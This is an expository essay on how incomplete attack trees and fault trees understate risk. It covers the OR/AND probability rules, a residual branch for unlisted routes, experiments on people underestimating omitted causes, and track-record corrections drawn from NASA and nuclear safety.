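# Incomplete attack trees: how much risk lies in the routes nobody listed, and how it grows with the attacker's ability

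## What an attack tree calculates and what a missing branch does to the result

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The analyst puts the goal at the top, the alternative ways to reach it below, then the steps each alternative needs, and so on down to actions simple enough to judge one at a time. Security engineers use attack trees to compare threats, decide where to spend money on defence, and sometimes estimate the probability that an attacker succeeds. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) lists nuclear control systems, smart grids and railway control among the applications.

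The number an attack tree produces covers only the routes its makers listed, and attackers sometimes use others. How much of the risk comes from unlisted routes depends partly on the attacker, since a cleverer attacker will find more of them. The extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning attacks.

### From fault trees to attack trees

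Attack trees grew out of fault trees, which are used in accident analysis. A fault tree is the same kind of diagram without an adversary. The event at the top is a mishap, and the branches are the component failures and human errors that would cause it. According to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the technique in 1962, and its first successful use was on the Minuteman, a nuclear missile. Security researchers borrowed it about thirty years later. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a 2014 survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, traces the development from Weiss's "threat logic trees" of 1991 to a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, where the name "attack tree" first appears. Many writers credit only the security expert Bruce Schneier.

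*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a safe as its example. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for it to be installed badly. Any one of these is enough, so they are the children of an OR node. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, which succeeds only if all its children do, because the thief has to get the owner to say the combination aloud and also has to be listening. Schneier marked each action at the bottom of the tree "possible" or "impossible", worked upwards, and found two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Costs can be calculated the same way. The cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest child, and the cost of an AND node is the sum of its children's costs.

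Schneier wrote that once you know those two attacks, "you know exactly how to defend this system against attack". This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote a few paragraphs earlier, when he called the same tree incomplete and asked his readers how many other attacks they could think of.

### The arithmetic, for a stolen signing key

Probabilities travel up the tree by two rules, which Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025), in *strideSEA*, apply in their standard form. If the branches below a node succeed with probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pn, independently of one another, then:

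- AND node: P = p1 × p2 × … × pn
- OR node: P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

The attacker fails at an OR node only by failing on every branch, so the chance of success is one minus the product of the branches' chances of failure.

Suppose a software company signs its updates with a secret key, and customers' computers install whatever carries that signature. Anyone who steals the key can ship malicious code under the company's name. The company's analysts think of three ways to steal it and estimate how likely a given attacker is to manage each one in a given period. (The numbers are invented.)

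| Route | What it takes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Obtain an administrator's password (0.2) AND get past the second login check (0.1) | 0.02 |
| Bribed insider | Pay an employee who can reach the key | 0.01 |
| Server exploit | Break into the machine holding the key through a software flaw | 0.03 |

The credentials route is an AND node, so its probability of success is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The three routes sit under an OR node. All three fail with probability 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941, so the attacker gets the key with probability about 0.059. We call this P_K, the probability of success through the listed routes.

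The steps may not be independent, since one infected laptop could yield both the password and the second login code. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) warn in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual written for NASA, that the true value of an AND node can then be well above the product. If everyone able to beat the second check also has the password, the credentials route succeeds with probability 0.1, five times the figure in the table. Dependence matters less under an OR node, where the sum of the branches (here 0.06) is never below the true value, provided the branch values are right and no branch is missing.

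The OR rule also describes an attacker who tries everything until something works. Kordy and colleagues report that Yager found this unrealistic in most situations and proposed instead an attacker who picks the action most likely to succeed. Against that attacker, the company would lose its key with probability 0.03.

### Adding the branch that nobody drew

Now suppose there are ways to steal the key that the analysts missed: an old backup in a supplier's warehouse, say, or a flaw in the chip that stores it. The analysts cannot draw these one by one, since they have not thought of them. They can still draw one extra branch under the top OR node to stand for all of them together. This is the residual branch. Its probability, P_U, is the chance that the attacker succeeds through at least one unlisted route, and the probability of success by any route at all is

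P_T = 1 − (1 − P_K)(1 − P_U).

With P_U at 0.05, P_T is 1 − 0.941 × 0.95, or about 0.106, nearly double the risk from the listed routes alone. The listed routes account for about 56% of the total, and this share, P_K divided by P_T, is the tree's completeness factor. The calculation again assumes that the branches are independent, but this has little effect here, because P_T must lie between 0.059 and 0.109 whatever the dependence between listed and unlisted routes.

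If an analyst later remembers the backup and adds it to the tree, its probability moves from P_U to P_K. P_T stays the same, because the warehouse itself has not changed.

The standard calculation has no residual branch for unlisted attacks. The OR formula covers only the children in the tree, so leaving a branch out gives the same result as including it with a probability of zero. Anyone who reads 0.059 as the chance of losing the key is therefore assuming, probably without noticing, that no attack outside the tree can work. Some of the formal literature builds this assumption into the definition of a tree. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) cites a semantics that defines a tree as its set of minimal attacks, meaning the combinations of actions that reach the goal and would fail if any action were dropped. For the signing key, that set has three members, none of which involves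 the backup in the warehouse.

If the branch values are right, 0.059 is a lower bound on the risk. But a lower bound does not answer most of the questions people bring to a tree. A board that will tolerate a risk of at most 10% needs to know whether P_T is below 0.1, and knowing P_K does not settle that. Or suppose the company eliminates the server exploit. The risk from the listed routes falls by about half, from 0.059 to 0.030, but with the residual branch included it falls by only about a quarter, from 0.106 to 0.078. If the company then closes the other two listed routes, the tree gives a risk of zero, although the attacker still succeeds one time in twenty through routes that were not listed.

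A missing branch distorts low, reassuring results most. Jawad and colleagues built trees for an online immunization-records system, assigning each action at the bottom a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. For the users' immunization records, they calculated 0.99 for denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline, and 0.1 for repudiation, in which a person does something malicious and can afterwards deny it. Adding a residual branch of 0.05 to each barely changes the first figure, to 0.9905, but raises the second to 0.145, an increase of 45%. Stamatelatos and colleagues similarly tell analysts to distrust any fault-tree result of one in a billion or less. They call such numbers "fictitious" and say they generally show only that the analyst has missed more likely ways for the mishap to happen.

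### Accidents and adversaries

Fault trees also leave things out. The NASA handbook warns that a tree covers only the faults the analyst judges realistic. This is less of a problem with machinery. Boeing's engineers took their probabilities from tests and from the operating histories of similar components. How often a valve fault occurs depends on the metal and the maintenance, so overlooking it does not make it more frequent. When it does occur, somebody records it, and the handbook tells the next analyst to check the tree for completeness against those records.

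An attacker looks for the route the defender left open. Schneier compared lengthening an encryption key to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower palisade around the whole target would do more good. The stronger the defences on the listed routes, the more reason an attacker has to go round them. If the company hardens its server, some attackers who would have tried the server will look for the backups instead, so P_U can rise as P_K falls. Mechanical failures don't shift in this way, since replacing a valve does not make the pipes burst more often.

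For this reason, some of the handbook's rules of thumb work poorly for attack trees. The handbook lets the analyst stop developing a branch under an OR gate once its probability is plainly far below that of its neighbours. This makes sense for pumps and relays, but an attacker who finds the neighbours well guarded may pick that branch. The handbook also advises against modelling "errors of commission", in which a person takes some unforeseen action. Attacks consist almost entirely of such actions, but the handbook leaves them out because the analyst would have to consider an almost unlimited range of them.

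In one respect, though, an adversary is less dangerous than rust. A corroded valve fails whether or not anybody knows about the corrosion, while a flaw in the key-storing chip does no harm until somebody finds it. A viable route is one that would work if an attacker found it and carried it out, and an unlisted viable route adds to P_U only so far as this particular attacker can do both. So P_U is not a fact about the company alone. A bored student and a foreign intelligence service face the same building and the same viable routes, and the value of P_U differs between them, perhaps enormously. (Analysts can forget obstacles as well as routes, and a forgotten alarm makes the tree too gloomy.)

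### What practitioners do about completeness

Schneier advised thinking of every attack, giving the tree to someone else to add more, and repeating the process, possibly over several months. He conceded that even then there is "always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

*Attack Trees* (Shostack, 2014), a handbook chapter for software teams, gives a procedure for finding missing branches. After drawing the tree, the analyst returns to each node and asks whether it could happen another way, and whether considering other attackers or motives would add anything. The analyst can also compare the tree with STRIDE (Microsoft's scheme of six kinds of threat), published libraries of attacks, or the research literature. One of Shostack's examples, a set of trees for attacks on American elections, came from a team that had combined a literature review with brainstorming and its own research.

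Work of this kind is worth doing because it adds missing routes to the tree, but it does not measure how much remains unlisted. Shostack says there is no way to know how many nodes a branch should have, and so no way to know when it is complete. He gives the example of a safe whose owner never considered that a thief might pour liquid nitrogen on the metal and then hit it with a hammer. That attack fits poorly under any of Schneier's four branches, and it is one answer, fifteen years later, to the question Schneier put to his readers.

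The lists that analysts check their trees against are also incomplete. *SynAT* (2026) describes software that assembles attack trees from online discussions. Security analysts reviewed 121 of these trees and accepted 102. They rejected six because they were hard to understand and 13 because Huawei's security knowledge base already contained the attack. This suggests that a team could check its tree diligently against a large company's curated library and still miss many attacks, although it does not show that the 102 would have worked against any particular Huawei product. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter test, which uses formal methods to verify a tree against a mathematical model of the system, but this test covers only what the model includes.

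Of the trees Shostack reproduces, one by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners comes closest to having a residual branch. It has three boxes labelled "Other", none of which contains a number. To put a number in such a box, an analyst would need to know how large P_U is for an ordinary tree drawn by competent people, and how it changes when the attacker is more capable than the people who drew it. And if P_U is so large that a figure like 0.059 is a small part of the real risk, what is the tree still good for?

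## Why people underestimate what a tree leaves out

Most analysts who want a number for the residual branch will have to guess it, at least at first. Psychologists have studied such guesses since the 1970s, using trees and lists about cars and illnesses rather than attacks. People usually guess too low, and expertise helps less than one would hope.

### The car that would not start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three researchers had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "All Other Problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start and estimated how many delays each branch caused.

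Two smaller groups saw the tree with three of the six named branches missing. Leaving the ignition system off the tree doesn't make ignition faults less likely, so these students should have moved the share of the missing branches to "other". The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The psychologists later repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

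| Who | Branches missing | Share given to "other" | Share due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 0.078 | |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| 13 mechanics | None | 0.060 | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 0.215 | 0.441 |

In the pruned tree, "other" should have received the combined share that people with the full tree gave to "other" and the three missing branches. The 29 students who gave "other" 14% in effect gave their tree a completeness factor of 86%. Based on the full-tree group's answers, it was 53%. Most of the difference went to the branches still shown, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought it less likely that the car would fail to start at all. A reader of a short attack tree may likewise underestimate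 P_T as well as P_U.

With the same branches missing, the mechanics gave "other" about half of what they should have, while the students gave it less than a third. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. This seems slightly too harsh, though the mechanics' error was still large for people who repair cars professionally.

The psychologists compared the answers with other people's opinions, not with repair records. They found that people give the same failures a much smaller share when they are unlisted than when they are listed, but we can't tell from the experiment which share is closer to the truth.

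### Where the missing share goes

The psychologists' own explanation was availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Drivers know about ignition trouble, but the words "All Other Problems" do little to remind them of it.

The underestimate could have explanations other than forgetting. A loose cable between the battery and the starter could be a battery problem or a starting problem, so someone who sees no branch for the starting system may reasonably count it as a battery problem. People may also assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

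Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible. Separately, they watched people list causes of the fault, to see what came to mind, and sort causes into categories, to see where the categories were unclear. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity adds to the error wherever the tree's designers cannot remove it. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although the participants had clear ideas about what makes a tree credible.

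The result on credibility may not carry over to a tree made by a consultant, since a laboratory cover story gives people little reason to defer. Ambiguity matters in security too, because an analyst who hears of a new attack might classify it as another case of stolen credentials. The tree would then nominally cover the attack, but the number on the credentials branch would still be the one the analyst chose before hearing of it.

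Fox and Clemen offer another mechanism in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They suspect that people begin by giving every listed possibility an equal share, then adjust too little towards what they believe. In their studies the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related work from 2003, supports the effect, though it depended more on context than expected. Equal shares also can't fully explain the car results. They would have given "other" a quarter on the pruned trees, but all three groups who saw those trees gave it less.

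If Fox and Clemen are even partly right that people start by giving every branch equal probability, analysts can lower their estimate for "other" just by splitting the routes they have already listed. The starting estimate for "other" is a quarter when the tree lists three routes, and it falls to a tenth if the analyst splits those three into nine.

### Support theory

The psychologists Tversky and Koehler developed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support s(A), roughly the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

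P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now let A be a broad description covering two specific possibilities, A1 and A2, that cannot both be true. Then

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Unpacking a category, which means naming the things in it, therefore generally raises its judged probability. Packing them back under one label lowers it.

In the car experiment, the students' shares on the full tree can serve as the formula's measures of support. The battery, fuel and other-engine branches have a combined support of 0.533, and everything else has 0.468. When everything else was packed into "other", that branch got a share of 0.140, so its support must have dropped to about 0.087, which is 19% of 0.468. The same calculation also gives 19% for the students who saw the other pruned tree, and 35% for the mechanics.

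So the students underestimated the unlisted causes, relative to the listed ones, by a factor of about five, and the mechanics did so by a factor of about three. An analyst with the students' bias would assign about 0.01 to the signing-key tree's residual branch when the correct value was 0.05. But these factors come from a few dozen people thinking about one car, so nobody should use them to correct a real tree.

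Doctors make the same kind of error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors judged the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis and two more conditions. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average. Doctors with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and they gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% from doctors with the short list.

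Forgetting cannot explain all of this. Redelmeier and colleagues also described a 67-year-old heart-attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death later within the year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten. Physicians already know that a patient who survives this year may die in the next, yet the four average probabilities added up to 164% instead of 100%. Naming a possibility seems to draw attention to it and make it look more likely, even when nobody had forgotten it.

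The effect also influences decisions. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Of these students, 20% recommended a brain scan when the description listed only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did when it also listed four more serious conditions. A security budget could easily shift in the same way, depending on which attacks someone happened to list.

### What reduces the error

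Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. For an attack tree, this means writing out as many further routes as possible before estimating the risk from those still unlisted.

In experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), Ofir found that people who had to generate only a few reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who had to generate many. Generating many reasons felt difficult, and people took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were not very common. Two further experiments indicated that people who know little about the subject rely on this feeling, while those who know more rely on the reasons they have recalled. Brainstorming should therefore work better for an experienced analyst than for a newcomer, who may decide after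 an hour that the tree must be nearly complete because nothing else comes to mind.

Ofir's better-informed participants were more accurate than the others, but they still did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

Unpacking can also make estimates too high. Every group of physicians in Tel Aviv overestimated how likely its outcome was, compared with published frequencies. Slovic and colleagues recall that leading researchers on recombinant DNA soon regretted mentioning the remote risks of their work in public, because discussing a hazard makes it easier to imagine and so seem more likely, whatever the evidence. An analyst who writes out thirty exotic ways to steal a key may well make the residual branch too large. Corrections based on past accidents depend less on imagination.

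### Threats that analysts miss

None of these experiments used an attack tree, and they would be hard to run on a real one because nobody knows which branches it is missing. Slovic and colleagues had removed the branches themselves, so they could calculate that 0.468 was due.

The students also differed from analysts in that a single word would have reminded them of what was missing, the ignition system. Analysts who draw their own tree have already included every attack they thought of, so the remainder consists of attacks they didn't think of, including some that nobody has invented yet. Availability should therefore distort their estimate of the remainder even more than it distorted the students'. But a careful analyst will seldom forget anything as big as an ignition system, so there may be less to underestimate.

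Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, thinks an expert's verdict that a tree is complete probably rests on experience of what complete and incomplete trees for similar problems look like, and of what people typically forget. To judge this well, an expert has to see many cases and learn the right answer to them. Security analysts seldom learn the right answer, because a year without a break-in could mean that the tree was complete or that nobody competent tried.

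A catalogue of known threats is the closest thing security has to an answer key. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen used one to count the threats that 57 master's students in computer science overlooked. The students worked in teams and applied STRIDE, which comes with a catalogue of threat trees, to a newspaper publisher's online system. Security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied, then checked the teams' reports.

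In the first two years of the study, ten student teams found 21 threats on average and overlooked 39. The average team found 36% of the applicable threats, while Scandariato and colleagues had set a standard of 80%. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls and found 31%. Results varied widely, from one team that missed two threats to another that missed 52 and found eight. Among the first ten teams, those who worked longer did not find more. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that considered the search for threats harder tended to do better, possibly because they had a more accurate idea of the task.

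The 36% figure is not a completeness factor, because it counts every threat equally, and a team that found the most likely third of the threats could have covered most of the probability. Practising analysts might also do better than students. But the test was lenient in one respect, because it counted a threat as overlooked only if the threat was in the catalogue the students were using. Missing a route that the catalogue also lacked did not lower a team's score.

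### Trees drawn by language models

A language model won't skip entries in a catalogue out of boredom, as a person might, so it is reasonable to hope that models will draw fuller trees. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services in which a series of AI agents read an application's source code and write attack trees for it. Across seven applications, the system produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. Dividing up the work seems to increase coverage, since the same model covered clearly less when the researchers gave it the whole job in a single call. The individual items from the single call were as good or better.

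A tree can cover many kinds of attack and still leave out routes, though. For five of the seven applications, the trees touched every category of attacker tactic in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but this again compares the trees with a list of what people already know. Leo and colleagues had a panel of language models grade the trees, and human experts reviewed the results. If the panel's models miss the same routes as the model that wrote the tree, they will not mark the tree down for omitting them. The system's designers seem to have allowed for omissions, since the system pauses to ask a human reviewer whether any threats are missing.

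Other researchers use attack graphs, which show the paths from an attacker's starting point to the target. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares graphs that human experts and several language models made of the same security exercises. For one website, GPT-4o's graph had four nodes and left out key elements, while o3, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included all the essential information. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. The comparison tests whether a model can describe an exercise that has already taken place, which is easier than foreseeing an attack.

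Language models, like people, are also sensitive to presentation. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) gave language models attack graphs for seven scenarios and asked them to choose defences within a budget. When the graph was spelled out, the models often came close to the mathematical optimum, though they became less reliable as the graphs grew. They also rated a poor strategy much more highly when the researchers labelled it "optimal".

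The study's optimum is the best defence against the paths in the graph. Malacaria and Zhang based their graphs on well-documented incidents, and the graph for a poisoned software update contains a single path.

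## Estimating the residual branch from track records

Guesses at the residual branch are usually too low, so risk analysts rely mainly on the track record of earlier analyses. If systems of some kind have failed more often than their fault trees predicted, the excess shows roughly how much such trees leave out, and an analyst can allow for that in the next one. Nearly all of this work comes from nuclear power and spaceflight and concerns accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

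### A category for everything else

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used fault trees to estimate how often a nuclear reactor would have a catastrophic accident. Critics replied that the list of possible accidents is endless while any analysis is finite, so the accidents to worry about are the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, accepted this as a valid point about risk analysis. They rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because any alternative to reactors needs a risk analysis too, and that analysis will also have a gap. (The two gaps need not be the same size, though, and a cautious person could reasonably prefer the option with fewer surprises in it.)

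Kaplan and Garrick described a risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of the damage. To complete the list, they added a scenario called "other", which contains everything the rest of the list leaves out. They conceded that this looks like a logical trick, but thought it let people stop arguing about whether something is missing and ask what evidence there is about the probability of "other". Analysts always have one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in "other" has happened yet. If one had, they would already have listed it.

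An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to turn that evidence into an estimate. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a spread of belief over how frequent unlisted events might be, and then gives more weight to the frequencies that fit the record best. A clean record favours low frequencies. Suppose the software company with the signing key has gone ten years without a theft through an unlisted route. If its prior averaged 0.05 a year (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19), the ten clean years lower the estimate to 0.033. If it started by treating every annual probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the estimate is 0.083. Even after ten clean years, the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

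A worse problem is that analysts add an unlisted accident to the list once it happens, so the "other" category contains no accidents by definition, however many surprises there have been. To learn from surprises, analysts have to compare what happened with the list as it stood beforehand.

Garrick was still worried about completeness 37 years later. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, Garrick (2018) named it as the criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stands out over all others. He thought analysts knew how to do better and mostly chose not to, because regulations did not require it. But somebody had already thought of all the gaps he described, such as sabotage and the failure of roads and power lines around a damaged plant. More diligence would fill those gaps, but it would presumably help less with the ones nobody has thought of.

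### Working backwards from the total

Everett and Dezfuli's NASA-sponsored paper, *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018), proposed a method that starts from the total risk and subtracts the listed risk to find the unlisted part. They add an event called "unknown causes", which is the residual branch, beside the listed branches under an OR gate. They do this for the whole system and for any subsystem that may have unlisted causes of failure.

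The analyst then needs a belief about P_T that does not come from the tree. For rockets, experience supplies one. Launch vehicles have historically never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a new design is unlikely to fail less than once in 500, however good its fault tree looks. The tree supplies P_K in the usual way, and turning the OR rule round gives the rest:

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K).

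In Everett and Dezfuli's example, P_K is about 0.1 and P_T about 0.3, so P_U is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. The unknown causes are more than twice as likely as all the known ones together to bring the system down.

For the signing key, P_K was 0.059. Suppose that three of 20 similar companies lost a key while facing similar attackers over the same period, which suggests a P_T of 0.15. Then P_U is 0.091 / 0.941, or about 0.097, and the tree's completeness factor is 39%. The company can therefore use other companies' losses to estimate the risk from routes it can't name.

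But three losses among 20 companies is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3% to 38%. At the top of that range, P_U would be 0.34. At the bottom, P_T would be smaller than P_K, which is impossible because the total includes the listed routes. Everett and Dezfuli treat such a contradiction as a sign of conflicting assumptions, and they replace the single numbers with distributions to deal with it. With distributions averaging 0.1 for P_K and 0.3 for P_T, their simulation gives an average P_U of 0.23. They assume that P_K and P_U are high or low together, as they would be if both depended mainly on how well an organisation manages safety.

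The tree's result is also evidence about the total risk if the analyst can estimate the completeness factor, the share of the risk that the tree captures. Everett and Dezfuli took a factor averaging 0.3 from NASA's guidelines for new systems developed under time pressure, such as the Space Shuttle. If a tree typically captures 30% of the risk and this one gives 0.1, the total should be near 0.33. The analyst's prior estimate was 0.3. Combining the two with Bayes' theorem gives 0.32 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.079. The estimate changes little because the two figures were already close. An analyst who set the completeness factor at 1, as standard practice in effect does, would get the tree's own answer.

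Subtraction puts any error in the listed branches into P_U, so if the company has underestimated the risk from bribery, the missing risk will be attributed to unlisted routes. The formula also misleads if the company reuses it after improving its defences, because the P_T of 0.15 came from companies that still had the weaknesses it has fixed. Eliminating the server exploit, for example, cuts P_K to 0.030, and with P_T still at 0.15 the formula raises P_U from 0.097 to 0.124, as if the repair had opened new routes. The analyst should keep P_U at 0.097 and let P_T fall, unless there is reason to think that attackers will switch to other routes.

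### How far past analyses fell short

This method needs outside estimates of both P_T and the completeness factor. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives, for several systems, the ratio of the actual risk early in the system's life to the part of it that people knew about, or could have known about, at the time. The completeness factors in the table are the inverses of these ratios.

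| System | Actual risk ÷ known risk | Completeness factor |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle, before flight 25 | About 5 | 20% |
| Space Shuttle, before flight 87 | About 3 | 33% |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets, early flights | About 10 | 10% |
| Atlas rocket, early flights | About 3 | 33% |
| Delta rocket, early flights | About 1 | About 100% |
| Nuclear reactors, core melts | 4 to 10 | 10% to 25% |

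The Shuttle figures rest on earlier work by Hamlin and colleagues, who took a risk model from late in the program and applied it to the Shuttle as it had been before each flight. For the first flight, the model gave a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. The two fatal accidents began with hot gas leaking past a booster seal (Challenger) and a piece of foam hitting the wing (Columbia). To remove what these accidents had taught, Benjamin reset the probabilities of booster failure and debris strikes to their much lower values from late in the program. The result represents the risk that a careful analyst would have calculated at the time.

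No such analyst existed. One early prediction for the Shuttle was 1 in 35, about a third of the retrospective figure of 1 in 12. Another was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which was too low by a factor of at least 80.

Rockets without crews fail often enough for the failures to be counted directly. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 launch attempts failed between 1957 and 1999. For Molniya and Soyuz, two closely related Soviet rockets, Benjamin and colleagues fitted a steep curve to the early flights and a much flatter one to the known risks. The steep curve starts at a failure probability of 0.72 and the flat one at 0.073, which gives the ratio of 10. They seem to have estimated the known risks by extending the later, steadier part of the record back to the first flight. If so, the calculation doesn't use a list of causes, and the ratio measures how unreliable the rockets were when new, for whatever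 reason. Delta had almost no gap between the two curves because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year.

The nuclear ratio is the only one in the table that tests a prediction published in advance. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 2014 there had been three such accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. Two, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, and counting only that period gives the ratio of 10. Benjamin and colleagues class only the third, Fukushima, as a known risk. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked adequate instruments, which the study had not allowed for, and at Chernobyl they took actions of a kind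 that risk analyses then left out.

But three accidents are so few that they are compatible with any true ratio from just under 1 to about 12, by the same 95% standard as before. The study was also about American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

Hindsight distorts these numbers in both directions. It makes the Shuttle's gap look too small, because the "known" risk comes from a modern model that the engineers of 1981 did not have. The figure for actual risk is also too low if the Shuttle had dangerous faults that never showed themselves before it retired. But the gap can also look too large, because it can include causes that people knew about but thought unlikely. Benjamin and colleagues say they are measuring "unknown or underappreciated" risks together. For an attack tree, such a measure would combine missing branches with branches whose estimates are too low,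 and only the missing ones belong in P_U.

They turned the ratios into rules of thumb for how much to add to a calculated risk. A system with at least 125 flights behind it, and a failure rate that has levelled off, needs no addition. A new system built under serious time pressure, with new technology and a hierarchical management, needs about four times the known risk on top. The most rushed projects need up to nine times. If the signing-key company belonged in the middle group, its P_T would be about 0.29, twice the figure from the competitors' losses. (Multiplying works only while the risks are small. A P_K of 0.2 with the largest addition would give a probability of 2.)

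The gap closes with experience. For every launch vehicle in the study, the total risk fell by half over about 40 flights, because engineers removed each hidden cause once they found it. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's external tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive, more debris hit the Shuttle and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

Benjamin and colleagues express the gap as a ratio because they think that reducing known risks tends to reduce unknown ones as well. After Columbia, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for damage from foam, and the photographs would have shown damage from micrometeoroids too. Similarly, an alarm on any unusual use of the signing key could catch thieves who took an unlisted route. But fixing one flaw in one server protects against nothing else and may only divert the thief, so the ratio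 of unlisted to listed risk may go up.

### When the whole analysis is wrong

A missing branch is only one of the ways a risk estimate can go wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

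A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is right. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

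One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, the model and the arithmetic. In 1954 American physicists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out an unlisted route, a reaction involving lithium-7 that produced most of the energy.

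Another of their cases is a safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. The analysis put the chance of the collider producing matter that would consume the Earth below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. With a one in ten thousand chance of error at each step, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth and stars having survived similar natural collisions, but observers would see such survival even in a universe where it was rare. Their correction lowered the bound on the risk. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, which is why the formula also needs P(X | not A).

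For the signing key, suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its tree is seriously flawed, and that the thief would succeed with probability 0.3 if it is. The thief's overall probability of success is then 0.8 × 0.059 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.107. A residual branch of 0.05 gave almost the same answer. The company should not apply both corrections in full, because missing branches are among the tree's flaws and would be counted twice.

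The formula is most useful for arguments that may well be sound. Physicists can hope to show that a collider is safe, and an error in their argument would be an exception. An attack tree almost certainly omits something, so if "sound" means complete, P(A) is close to zero and the answer depends almost entirely on P(X | not A). In the collider debate, Ord and colleagues wrote that we have very little idea what value to give that term. The same is true for an attack tree, where the term is close to P_T, the quantity the analyst wanted to estimate.

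### Residual entries in estimates of AI risk

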